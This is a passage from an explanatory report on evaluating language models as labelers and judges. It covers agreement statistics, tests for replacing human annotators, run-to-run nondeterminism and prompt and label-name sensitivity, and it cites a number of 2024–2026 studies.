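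Mistakes in the reference labels also distort recall more when a label is rare. Suppose the annotators catch all 100 threats but wrongly mark 1 in 200 harmless messages as high risk, which adds about 50 messages to the 100 real threats. A flawless model would flag only the real threats and have a recall of 100 / 150, or 0.67. It is therefore worth rereading the 50 "missed" messages before attributing the low recall to the model.

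Counting verdicts is risky for the same reason. The model flags 5.85% of messages, so a manager who takes that as the share of threats will overestimate the true share almost sixfold. Statisticians can correct the estimate if they know the model's error rates.

### Ordered severity levels

Emergency departments commonly sort patients into five levels of urgency, but three are enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose a nurse assesses 100 callers to a medical advice line and labels 60 low urgency, 30 medium and 10 high. Two models each match the nurse on 90 callers. Model A mixes up neighboring levels, labeling 5 high-urgency callers medium and 5 medium-urgency callers high. Model B mixes up the extremes, labeling 5 high-urgency callers low and 5 low-urgency callers high.

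If callers labeled medium see a doctor the same day and callers labeled low are advised to rest at home, Model A's errors delay care for five emergency callers by some hours, while Model B's errors leave five emergency callers at home. The two models have the same accuracy and ordinary kappa.

*Weighted kappa*, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the levels:

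weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

With *linear* weights, the penalty is the number of levels by which the two labels differ, divided by the largest possible difference. On a three-level scale, the penalty is 0.5 for answering medium when the correct label is high, and 1 for answering low. *Quadratic* weights square these penalties, giving 0.25 and 1.

For Model A with quadratic weights, ten errors at 0.25 each give an average penalty of 0.025 per caller. The nurse and the model each label 60% of callers low, 30% medium and 10% high. If they assigned labels independently at these rates, they would be one level apart for 42% of callers and two levels apart for 12%, so the average penalty by chance would be 0.42 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.225. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 0.025 / 0.225, or 0.89.

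| | Model A (neighboring levels) | Model B (extremes) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.89 | 0.56 |

A study has to name its weights, since weighted kappa for the same Model B verdicts ranges from 0.56 to 0.81 depending on the weights. Weighted kappa also doesn't account for the direction of an error. It gives the same penalty for labeling a high case low, which can kill a patient, as for labeling a low case high, which wastes an ambulance.

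Clinicians therefore report the direction of errors separately. *Under-triage* means placing a patient at too low a level, and *over-triage* means placing one too high. Both models under-triage 5 callers, which is 5% of all callers but 50% of the emergencies. Readers need to know which group a figure like "5% under-triage" refers to. Reports also have to give both rates together, because a model that labels everyone high has no under-triage.

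These error rates also depend on the reference label. Suppose the nurse marks a caller with back pain as low, the model marks the caller as high, and the caller turns out to have a ruptured aorta. The model over-triaged if the reference is the nurse's label, but if the reference is the outcome, the model was right and the nurse under-triaged.

### Current models on social-science labels

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares Jev 1.13 with 19 language models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three GPT-5.6 models. The 18 tasks contained 7,977 items and covered topics such as stance, politeness, implicit hate speech and misinformation. Every model labeled the items zero-shot, and the reference was the single label that each dataset gives for an item. Ibrahim and Zaki preregistered their plan, used three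 tasks as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15.

Jev trailed the best language model on 14 of those 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points. The gap was statistically significant on 12. This comparison puts Jev at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the best model separately for each task, after seeing the results. But Jev also trailed Gemini 3.8 Flash, a single fixed model, with a median macro-F1 of 0.581 compared with 0.669. Jev beat five of the 19 language models on this measure, and it labeled the entire collection for $0.21. The best model for each task cost a median of 44 times as much.

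Jev came first on only one task, identifying features of Indian English dialect, and the size of its lead depended heavily on the measure. In macro-F1 it led by 4.2 points, which could be due to chance. In plain accuracy it led by about 25 points: of the 266 items, Jev was right and the best language model wrong on 106, while the reverse was true on 40. Macro-F1 gives every dialect feature equal weight, so Jev probably gained most of its lead on the common features.

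Scores varied more between tasks than between good models. The best macro-F1 was 92.5 on recognizing types of figurative language, but only 31.4 on rating empathy in peer-support conversations, below the 33.3 that random guessing gets. Ziems and colleagues, who assembled the original test suite, had reported 71.6 on the empathy task for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. RoBERTa had learned from examples how the annotators used the labels, while the 2026 models had only the written instructions. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the annotators followed conventions that the instructions don't convey.

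The fine-tuned RoBERTa model still beat the best 2026 model on 9 of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues had published a score, though empathy was an extreme case. A company with a few thousand trustworthy labels of its own should therefore test a small trained classifier before assuming that a frontier model will be more accurate.

### Judging research proposals

Some judgments have no codebook, such as which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

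The researchers' first opinions were almost useless as reference labels, because they matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate that another expert would match the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs. These pairs are unusually clear cases, and experts would agree far less on a random pair of proposals.

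The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other frontier models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. The small number of pairs also makes it hard to rank the models.

The figure for human agreement is also uncertain. Researchers seldom scored both proposals in a pair when the two came from different questions, so Baig and colleagues simulated a second opinion by taking one score for each proposal, possibly from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

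Fable 5's errors were concentrated in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, it scored 69%. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 right, which is well below chance. On these pairs, the models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they saw the same instructions as the human researchers, which said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. So part of the gap comes from the models applying a different standard, which better instructions might fix.

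A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the humans, who had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total.

Other tests of the same skill use other standards. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would collect citations fastest, so its standard was a later event. Frontier models did poorly, but *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues gave 12 frontier models 1,099 real proposals with labels derived from reviewers' assessments, and found that the models were persistently too ready to call weak methods sound. A model could be worse than experts at predicting what experts like but better at predicting what works. A laboratory choosing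 which experiments to run would care more about the second ability.

### Whether a model can replace an annotator

When no outside standard exists, researchers often compare models with people by their rates of agreement. The argument for replacing human annotators then runs as follows:

1. Researchers already accept labels from any competent, attentive annotator.
2. Competent annotators agree with each other at a certain rate.
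3. The model agrees with them at the same rate.
4. An annotator who agrees with the others as often as they agree among themselves is as good as they are.
5. The model can therefore do the annotators' job.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, offer strong evidence that recent models agree with human annotators about as often as the annotators agree with each other. They took one yes-or-no labeling task from each of 14 published political-science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers labeled all the texts themselves, without discussing hard cases, and gave the same codebooks to 13 models. Only one older, weaker model fell short of the researchers' level of agreement. The models also tended to disagree on the texts that had divided the researchers, and clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among both humans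 and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity causes much of the disagreement, and that the human label should not automatically be treated as correct when a model differs.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the large gaps that Ibrahim and Zaki found, because the two studies use different standards. Nakamura and colleagues compared models with people who had read the same codebook and nothing else. They wrote the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, though a check on three studies with original codebooks gave similar results. Ibrahim and Zaki compared models with labels from other teams, who sometimes used conventions that were not in the prompt. A model can therefore match a newcomer who has the same instructions and still fall well short of a trained team.

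### The alternative annotator test

"About as often" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, supply one that requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 labeled examples. It works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana, and keep the others, Ben and Carla.
2. For each example, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with Ana. If Ben, Carla and the model say "high risk" and Ana says "not high risk", the model gets 2 out of 2 and Ana gets 0.
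3. Compute the share of examples on which the model did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's share, because human labels cost more. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than what is left.
5. Repeat with Ben and then Carla left out, and correct for having run several tests.
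6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. With three annotators, this means two.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed when given the right style of prompt. Results often varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, which six skilled annotators had scored for features related to melanoma, the models passed on color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a hospital couldn't rely on one overall result for the task.

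The test compares a model with the available humans, so a model can pass with low accuracy. For one dataset, crowd workers chose among 16 possible relationships between two words. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time and passed, because pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. On another dataset, where experts compared two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. Passing the word task means only that hiring another crowd worker would be no better, so it is no reason to trust the individual labels.

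The allowance, ε, is also generous. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With ε at 0.2, a model that does at least as well as the expert on 75% of examples can pass against an expert who does at least as well as the model on 90%. That may be sensible when experts are scarce, but it means a model can pass against experts while being noticeably worse than they are.

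When a label is rare, the basic test can pass a rule that never finds it. Suppose the inbox company draws 100 messages, one of them a threat, and all three annotators label every message correctly. The rule that never flags anything ties with each annotator on 99 messages and loses on one. It therefore does at least as well as the annotator on a 0.99 share of the messages, while the annotator does at least as well as the rule on all of them, a share of 1.00. With ε at 0.1, the rule only has to exceed 0.90, so it "beats" all three annotators (t = −9) without being able to find a threat. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for unbalanced labels, which the company would need here.

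The original test also assumes that the same people label all the examples, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each example, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement within the mixed group with agreement within the all-human group. The model passes only if there is statistical evidence that the mixed group's agreement is no worse. About 100 examples are often enough for the test. On real datasets, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

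### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

The weakest step in the replacement argument is assuming that equal agreement means equal quality. For example, a two-label task might have 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them in Spanish. Each human annotator gets a random 10% wrong, independently of the others. The model gets all the English texts right and all the Spanish ones wrong. Two humans agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of texts. The model also agrees with each human on 82% of texts. With enough examples, it would pass the alternative annotator test.

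The humans make errors on different texts, so taking the majority label from three people reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Three copies of the model would still mislabel every Spanish text. For a researcher comparing Spanish and English speakers, the human errors add noise, but the model's errors could make the two groups look different when they aren't. Passing the test supports replacing one annotator on a panel with the model. Replacing the whole panel with copies of one model also removes the disagreement that might have exposed the problem.

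Errors that the model shares with the humans are harder still to find. Suppose 20 of the company's 100 threats are polite, such as "It would be a shame if one of your staff had an accident." If every annotator and the model read these as harmless, all 20 labels are wrong despite perfect agreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test on categorical labels always returns the annotators' majority vote, so a model that learned to recognize polite threats would score worse on the test. The pattern that Nakamura and colleagues found, with humans and models divided over the same texts, doesn't reveal these errors either, since they occur on texts on which everyone agrees. To find them, the company needs evidence from outside the panel, such as records of what the senders later did or test messages whose authors intended them as threats.

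## Whether the same prompt gives the same verdict twice

A model doesn't always give the same verdict when a caller sends the same prompt and input again, so copies of one model don't always repeat each other's mistakes. *Repeatability* is the agreement between these repeated verdicts.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Suppose the inbox company sends ten messages through one prompt three times.

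| Number of messages | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | High risk | High risk | High risk |
| 6 | Not high risk | Not high risk | Not high risk |
| 1 | High risk | High risk | Not high risk |
| 1 | Not high risk | High risk | Not high risk |

The simplest measure is the share of cases with the same label in every run, here 8 out of 10. This share falls as the number of runs grows, because each added run is another chance for a label to differ. If a message gets "high risk" in 98% of runs, two runs will match 96% of the time, but twelve runs will all match only 78% of the time. Studies with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared on this measure.

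The *flip rate*, the chance that two runs of the same case disagree, avoids the problem. Three runs of a message make three pairs, and for each of the two divided messages, two of the three pairs disagree. That is 4 disagreements in 30 pairs, or 13.3%.

Fleiss' kappa (1971) extends kappa to more than two raters, so researchers can treat each run as a rater. In an example with ten messages labeled three times each, eight messages get the same label in every run and two do not. Observed agreement is 26 pairs out of 30, or 0.867. Nine of the 30 labels are "high risk", so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is (0.867 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.68. If all eight consistently labeled messages had been "not high risk", the same disagreements on the other two would have given a kappa of only 0.26.

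### Why temperature zero is not enough

Random sampling is the obvious reason for a changed verdict. In the earlier example, the model gave "high" a probability of 0.88 and "not" 0.12 at a temperature of 1, so two runs would give different verdicts 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 they would differ about 4% of the time, and at 0.2 almost never.

Greedy decoding should remove what is left. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes that a temperature of zero should in theory produce the same output every time, and tested this on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), accuracy in those tests moved by double-digit percentages between identical runs. The models are old by now, but the cause still applies:

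1. Computers round. Imagine a calculator that keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the answer.
2. A model computes each token's raw score from very long sums. The chip splits these sums into parts, adds the parts in parallel and combines them. How it splits them depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it is processing together, which is called the *batch*.
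3. The caller doesn't control the batch. A provider groups requests from many customers, so the same message might share the chip with forty others at noon and two at midnight. Its raw scores then differ slightly.
4. The difference usually has no effect. If "high" has a score of 2 and "not" has 0, rounding won't reverse them. But if the scores are 1.004 and 1.001 at noon, they might be 1.002 and 1.003 at midnight. Under greedy decoding, the verdict then flips.

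*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how far token probabilities move between runs on several kinds of chip. Probabilities near 0 or 1 moved negligibly and those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly, as the temperature formula predicts. With two labels at a temperature of 1, a small change in the gap between the scores moves a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that change, so the same change moves a probability of 0.50 about 25 times as far as one of 0.99.

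Asking for reasoning before the label gives rounding differences more chances to change the verdict. Rounding can change a token when the top candidates are nearly tied, which can happen at hundreds of points in a page of reasoning but only once in a single-token verdict. One changed word early on can lead the model to a different argument and a different label.

He et al. (2025), at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that batches are the main reason hosted models look random to their users. They proposed *batch-invariant* computation, in which the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. This works, but it is slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch through the slower code and cut the number of tokens produced per second by 56%.

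*Prefix caching*, in which the provider stores its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it, can also make answers to the same prompt differ. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this by sending requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary. Reusing stored work changes how many tokens the chip processes in one pass, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. The inbox company would encounter caching constantly, because all its prompts begin with the same instructions. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

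Keeping more digits makes rounding differences smaller but takes more memory and time. Yuan and colleagues studied this numerical problem in 2025. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) instead tries further training to widen the gap between the leading tokens, so that rounding is less likely to reverse their order.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A prompt's verdict may change when the provider replaces the model, which two runs on the same afternoon can't show. Tang and Zheng warn that a hosted typed decision model may change while its name stays the same, and they ask researchers to report the exact version and the date of each run. Von der Heyde and colleagues ran two of their three models locally, partly because a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it.

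A company that uses a hosted model can watch for changes by saving 1,000 messages with their verdicts and sending the messages again every week. If repeats on the same day change 8 verdicts but one weekly repeat changes 45, something has probably changed at the provider. The company would still need reference labels to find out whether the new verdicts are better or worse.

### Repeats at low temperature

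Jev is very repeatable over short periods. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of contract review, reports 4 changed labels in 510, a flip rate of 0.8%, which is the figure Tang and Zheng use. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested Jev and two open models on yes-or-no questions. When they repeated 300 of the questions unchanged on Jev, at most 4 decisions (1.33%) differed. They use this rate as a floor, so rewording a prompt matters only if it changes clearly more verdicts than an identical repeat does. Nobody outside TypeSafe can tell whether rounding explains the changes.

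In November 2024, von der Heyde and colleagues ran each model twice on the German survey answers at a temperature of zero. Mistral NeMo gave identical labels both times. The *intraclass correlation* between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 to 0.95 for Llama 3.2. That measure is designed for numbers, but these labels were 22 unordered categories, so the share of changed labels would have been easier to interpret.

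The clearest comparison of temperatures comes from *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), which ran several automatic graders five times on the same 50 pairs of X-ray reports. One of them, RadMatch, used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to count errors. It gave the same count in all five runs for 82% of pairs at temperature 0, but for only 10% at temperature 1.

Exact repetition is a poor standard for judging the consistency of scores. In the same test, a grader built on Jev gave none of the 50 pairs exactly the same score in all five runs, probably because it summed many probabilities that each varied slightly. But it ranked the reports in almost the same order every time, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. Software that compares such a score with a threshold would change its decision only for reports very close to the threshold.

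### Repeats with sampling

Many studies sample on purpose or leave the temperature at its default. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, used a temperature of 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding. They asked six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, to sort 428 software problem reports into bugs caused by the project's own code, bugs caused by something outside it, and reports that weren't bugs. They ran three prompts on each model, three times each. All three runs of a prompt gave the same label for between 81.5% and 97.2% of reports, depending on the model and prompt, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

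Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used GPT-5-mini at default settings to judge flawed pieces of reasoning. The model answered yes or no to whether each piece contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed, and the two answers together determined one of four labels. When the model judged 200 items a second time, its answers to the two questions matched the first run 92.0% and 89.5% of the time, but the final label matched only 81.5% of the time, because a change in either answer changes the label. Their table of both runs gives a kappa of 0.68. The number of items labeled "hallucination" rose from 108 to 122.

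Agreement was lower on a more subjective task than on the software reports. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to detect ten biased patterns of thinking, such as mind reading and overgeneralization, in 2,530 texts from people seeking a therapist's advice. The study ran each model five times with each of two prompts.

| Model | Fleiss' kappa at temperature 0.5 | Fleiss' kappa at temperature 0.7 |
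|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.54 |

A small rise in temperature lowered agreement between repeated runs for both models. The choice of model mattered at least as much, and the newer model was less consistent.

*Introducing HALC* (Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which used two small models, Mistral 7B and Mistral NeMo, to label whether online comments discussed climate change. Each model labeled 100 comments 50 times with each of 100 prompts at default settings, for a total of 500,000 requests per model. Measured accuracy varied noticeably from one run to the next, but averaging five runs removed most of this variation. More accurate prompts also tended to be more repeatable, although Reich and colleagues had already excluded prompts below 70% accuracy.

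### A stable verdict can be wrong every time

If two runs give the same message different labels, at least one of the labels is wrong. But a label that never changes can be wrong too. For example, a classifier that treats any form of the word "kill" as a threat will mark "This refund process is killing me" as high risk on every run.

If two runs disagree on a share *d* of cases, their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − *d*/2. For the judge that Cox and colleagues used, *d* is 18.5%, so the average accuracy is at most 90.75%. Even if the runs had agreed on every case, their accuracy could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%.

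Zhang and colleagues measured how often current models repeat a mistake. They took 30 statements about contracts, each of which its contract supported, contradicted or did not mention, and sent each model the same request 12 times.

| Model | Same label in all 12 runs | Always right | Always wrong in the same way | Accuracy over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 29 of 30 | 24 | 5 | 80.6% |
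| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 25 | 5 | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 | 2 | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 24 | 5 | 82.5% |

Gemini never changed an answer, but one in six of its answers was wrong. Terra changed its answer on six statements but was slightly more accurate than Jev, which changed only one. Thirty statements are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show that a company can't rely on stability to choose the more accurate model. In the German survey study, Mistral NeMo also gave the same answers every time but was much less accurate than GPT-4o.

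A verdict that changes between runs is useful as a warning that it may be wrong. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, all three runs agreed on 80% of the bugs with an outside cause, compared with 92% to 94% for the other two categories. The models also misclassified about half of the bugs with an outside cause, a far higher share than in either of the other categories. A person checking verdicts could sensibly start with those that change.

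Sharma and colleagues argue that labels must be consistent before they can be valid, especially on a subject like distorted thinking, where people disagree so much. That is reasonable, but their test of validity was inconclusive, because experts who compared the model's labels with the original human ones showed no clear preference. They also found that small classifiers performed better when trained on the model's labels. This is weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because consistent labels are easier to learn whether or not they are right.

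### What majority voting repairs

People often deal with unstable verdicts by running the prompt several times and keeping the most frequent label. Suppose the inbox company does this with 1,000 messages, some of which the model labels correctly in a larger share of runs than others.

| Chance that one run is right | Messages | Right in one run | Right by majority of 5 | Right by majority of very many |
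|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 890 | 890 | 890 | 890 |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 936 | 943 | 950 |

Voting raises accuracy on the 60 messages that the model usually gets right, slightly lowers it on the ten that it usually gets wrong, and has no effect on the 40 that it always gets wrong. Running the model five times per message instead of once gives seven more correct verdicts in a thousand, and no number of runs can raise accuracy above 95%.

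The measured gains from voting are similarly modest. Reich and colleagues found that a majority vote over five runs raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, by only 0.01. Replacing the trained coders' reference labels with ones agreed by experts raised it by 0.10. Voting also reduced the number of replies with no usable label from an average of 0.89 to 0.15 per 100 comments. Zhang and colleagues also report small, uncertain gains from voting, and attribute much of the remaining error to wrong answers that the models repeated.

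For a single-token label, voting over many samples often gives the same result as one call with greedy decoding, because the majority label becomes the model's most probable label as the number of samples grows. Voting is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, because each run can take a different line of argument. The size of the majority can also serve as a confidence score.

Some researchers require more than a bare majority of runs to agree. Sharma and colleagues kept a label only if it appeared in at least four of the five runs, and excluded texts for which either prompt produced no such label. This removed 6% of the texts for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5, but 25% for GPT-4o at 0.7. A company that applied this rule to its inbox would have steadier verdicts on the messages it kept, but would still have to decide what to do with the rest.

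## Whether the verdict survives a change of prompt

*Prompt sensitivity* is the change in a model's verdicts when someone alters the prompt but not the task. Running the same prompt many times can't measure it.

### Which changes should make no difference

The inbox company could edit its prompt in many ways, and only some of them should affect the verdicts.

| Edit to the prompt | Does the task change? |
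|---|---|
| Write "all other messages" instead of "every other message" | No |
| Put the message above the rule instead of below it | No |
| List "not high risk" before "high risk" | No |
| Rename "high risk" to "A" and keep its definition | No |
| Extend "high risk" to threats against property | Yes |

For harder cases, the company can ask whether a careful person following each version would ever label the same message differently. Suppose someone replaces "threatens physical harm to any person" with "threatens to hurt someone", and a customer writes, "I'll hurt you where you feel it, in your bank account." That message is "not high risk" under the first wording and arguably "high risk" under the second, so the edit slightly changes the task. A model that changes its verdict on this message may be applying both prompts correctly. If it also changes its verdict on the customer who threatened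 to come to the office, it is prompt-sensitive.

The flip rate can also measure how often verdicts change between two prompts, rather than between two runs of the same prompt. If rewording the prompt changes 30 of 1,000 verdicts and rerunning the original changes 8, the new wording probably accounts for only about 22 of the 30 changes.

Comparing the accuracy of two prompts is not enough to tell whether they give the same verdicts. Two prompts that are each 90% accurate could agree on every message, or they could make their mistakes on different messages and disagree on 20% of them.

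### Preferences for words and positions

A model can favor a label before it has seen any evidence. Tang and Zheng point to older research in which a label's probability depended on its wording, its place in the list and how recently it had appeared in the prompt. A simple way to picture this is to split the gap between two labels' raw scores into two parts:

score gap = evidence in the message + preference for the label

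Suppose a model's preference between two labels is a number that is positive when the model favors the label for threats. The preference is −0.5 when the labels are "high risk" and "not high risk", so the model favors "not high risk". When the labels are changed to "urgent" and "routine", with the same definitions, the preference is +0.3 and the model favors "urgent".

| Message | Evidence | Probability of "high risk" | Probability of "urgent" |
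|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threat | 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Borderline message | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The new names barely affect the clear threat but reverse the verdict on the borderline message. If preferences work this way, prompt changes should mostly affect close cases. AnyJev divides out this kind of preference.

Changing the order of the options in a prompt can change many verdicts. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested open models that followed an expert codebook to identify what one political actor did to another. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the predictions on 312 examples, although every label and definition stayed the same. Sun and colleagues cite a separate test of Laya in which reordering the options gave a flip rate of 43%.

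### When a label's name outweighs its definition

The threat to burn down an empty warehouse is "not high risk" under the company's definition, but the name "high risk" suggests that the label should apply. For most messages, the name and the definition lead to the same label, so we can't tell from ordinary accuracy which one the model follows.

Sun and colleagues separated the two in September 2026 with 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invoices, AI agents' activity logs, security alerts and customer service. Each question had two written definitions, such as "No human attention is warranted" and "A human should inspect this run." They first attached the names "no" and "yes" in the natural way, then swapped the names and changed nothing else. A model that follows definitions would choose the same definition both times and return the opposite name. The table gives the share of questions on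 which each model chose a different definition after the swap. The Open-Jev figures include another 600 questions.

| Names swapped | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| false / true | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| absent / present | 47.8% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| negative / positive | 48.3% | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| rejected / accepted | 45.8% | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
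| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Jev's flip rate for "yes" and "no" is 24 times its rate on identical repeats. Open-Jev's lower rate for these names offers limited reassurance, because its balanced accuracy was only about 60% before any swap. Open-Jev also scores each option by averaging the name with a much longer definition, which may reduce the name's influence.

Swapping "yes" and "no" also made the scores worse at ranking cases. *AUC* is the chance that a case where the condition holds gets a higher score than a case where it doesn't. Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 that guessing gives, and Laya's fell from 0.938 to 0.232. An AUC below 0.5 means the scores rank cases in the wrong order more often than not, and moving the threshold can't fix this.

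When Sun and colleagues used random strings such as "xg6a6" as names, flip rates were 6.9% for Laya, 11.7% for Open-Jev and 2.0% for Jev. Accuracy before the swap was within 3.3 points of the accuracy with neutral names. The flips therefore come mainly from names that already mean something.

The same thing happens in ordinary language models. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* found that deleting every definition left accuracy unchanged, even though the definitions were sufficient on their own when the labels were A and B. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) summarizes further results from that study. On a set of routing tasks, renaming the options to A and B raised accuracy by 15.1 points, and the effect disappeared in all three versions of Laya when the researchers removed the label from the text of each option. An ordinary Qwen model that scored the same options was at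 least as sensitive to names. This suggests that the cause is how the options are written into the input, rather than the typed output.

Sun and colleagues suggest using neutral names and putting the meaning in the definitions, but their own results show that this can lower accuracy. On 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. The drop for Jev seems to be much smaller. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that cryptic names with one-line definitions were 1.1 points less accurate than readable names in one test and 2.3 points less accurate in another. It also cites a content-moderation study in which meaningless names did about five points better. A developer would have to test both kinds of name on labeled cases.

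Larger models don't always follow the written definition either. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) swapped two labels in the examples of a few-shot prompt. Given only those examples, Llama 3.3 70B moved between 66% and 91% of the affected predictions to the other label. Adding the original codebook, which contradicted the examples, reduced the share to 9% on one dataset and a little over 20% on another, but it stayed at about 80% on a third.

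A model that can recall a definition won't necessarily apply it. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) found that three small models did well when given a definition word for word and asked for its label, but that open models performed poorly when the codebook attached familiar labels to different definitions. Such tests are still rare. Tang and Zheng's audit included 27 papers on typed models that evaluated a model, and only one of them checked whether option names affected the answers.

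### Twenty wordings of one instruction

Every developer has to choose how to word a prompt. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks, ten formal and ten conversational, and kept the layout and labels fixed. Liu tested them on two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, at a temperature of zero.

The first task used 500 questions from the TREC dataset. The model had to classify each question as asking for a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation.

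| Accuracy over 20 prompts | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.6% | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 57.8% | 75.6% |

GPT-4o mini's best prompt told it to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer. Its worst prompt asked what kind of answer a person asking the question would expect. Their accuracies differ by 26.2 points, so the model must have labeled at least 131 of the 500 questions differently under the two prompts. The formal prompts averaged only about four points higher, so a rule such as "write formally" would not have removed most of the variation.

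Liu also measured how often two prompts give the same verdict, whether or not it is correct. For GPT-4o mini, agreement averaged about 71% and varied by more than 40 points across pairs of prompts. Some inaccurate prompts gave the same verdict as others up to 71% of the time, so agreement was a poor guide to accuracy.

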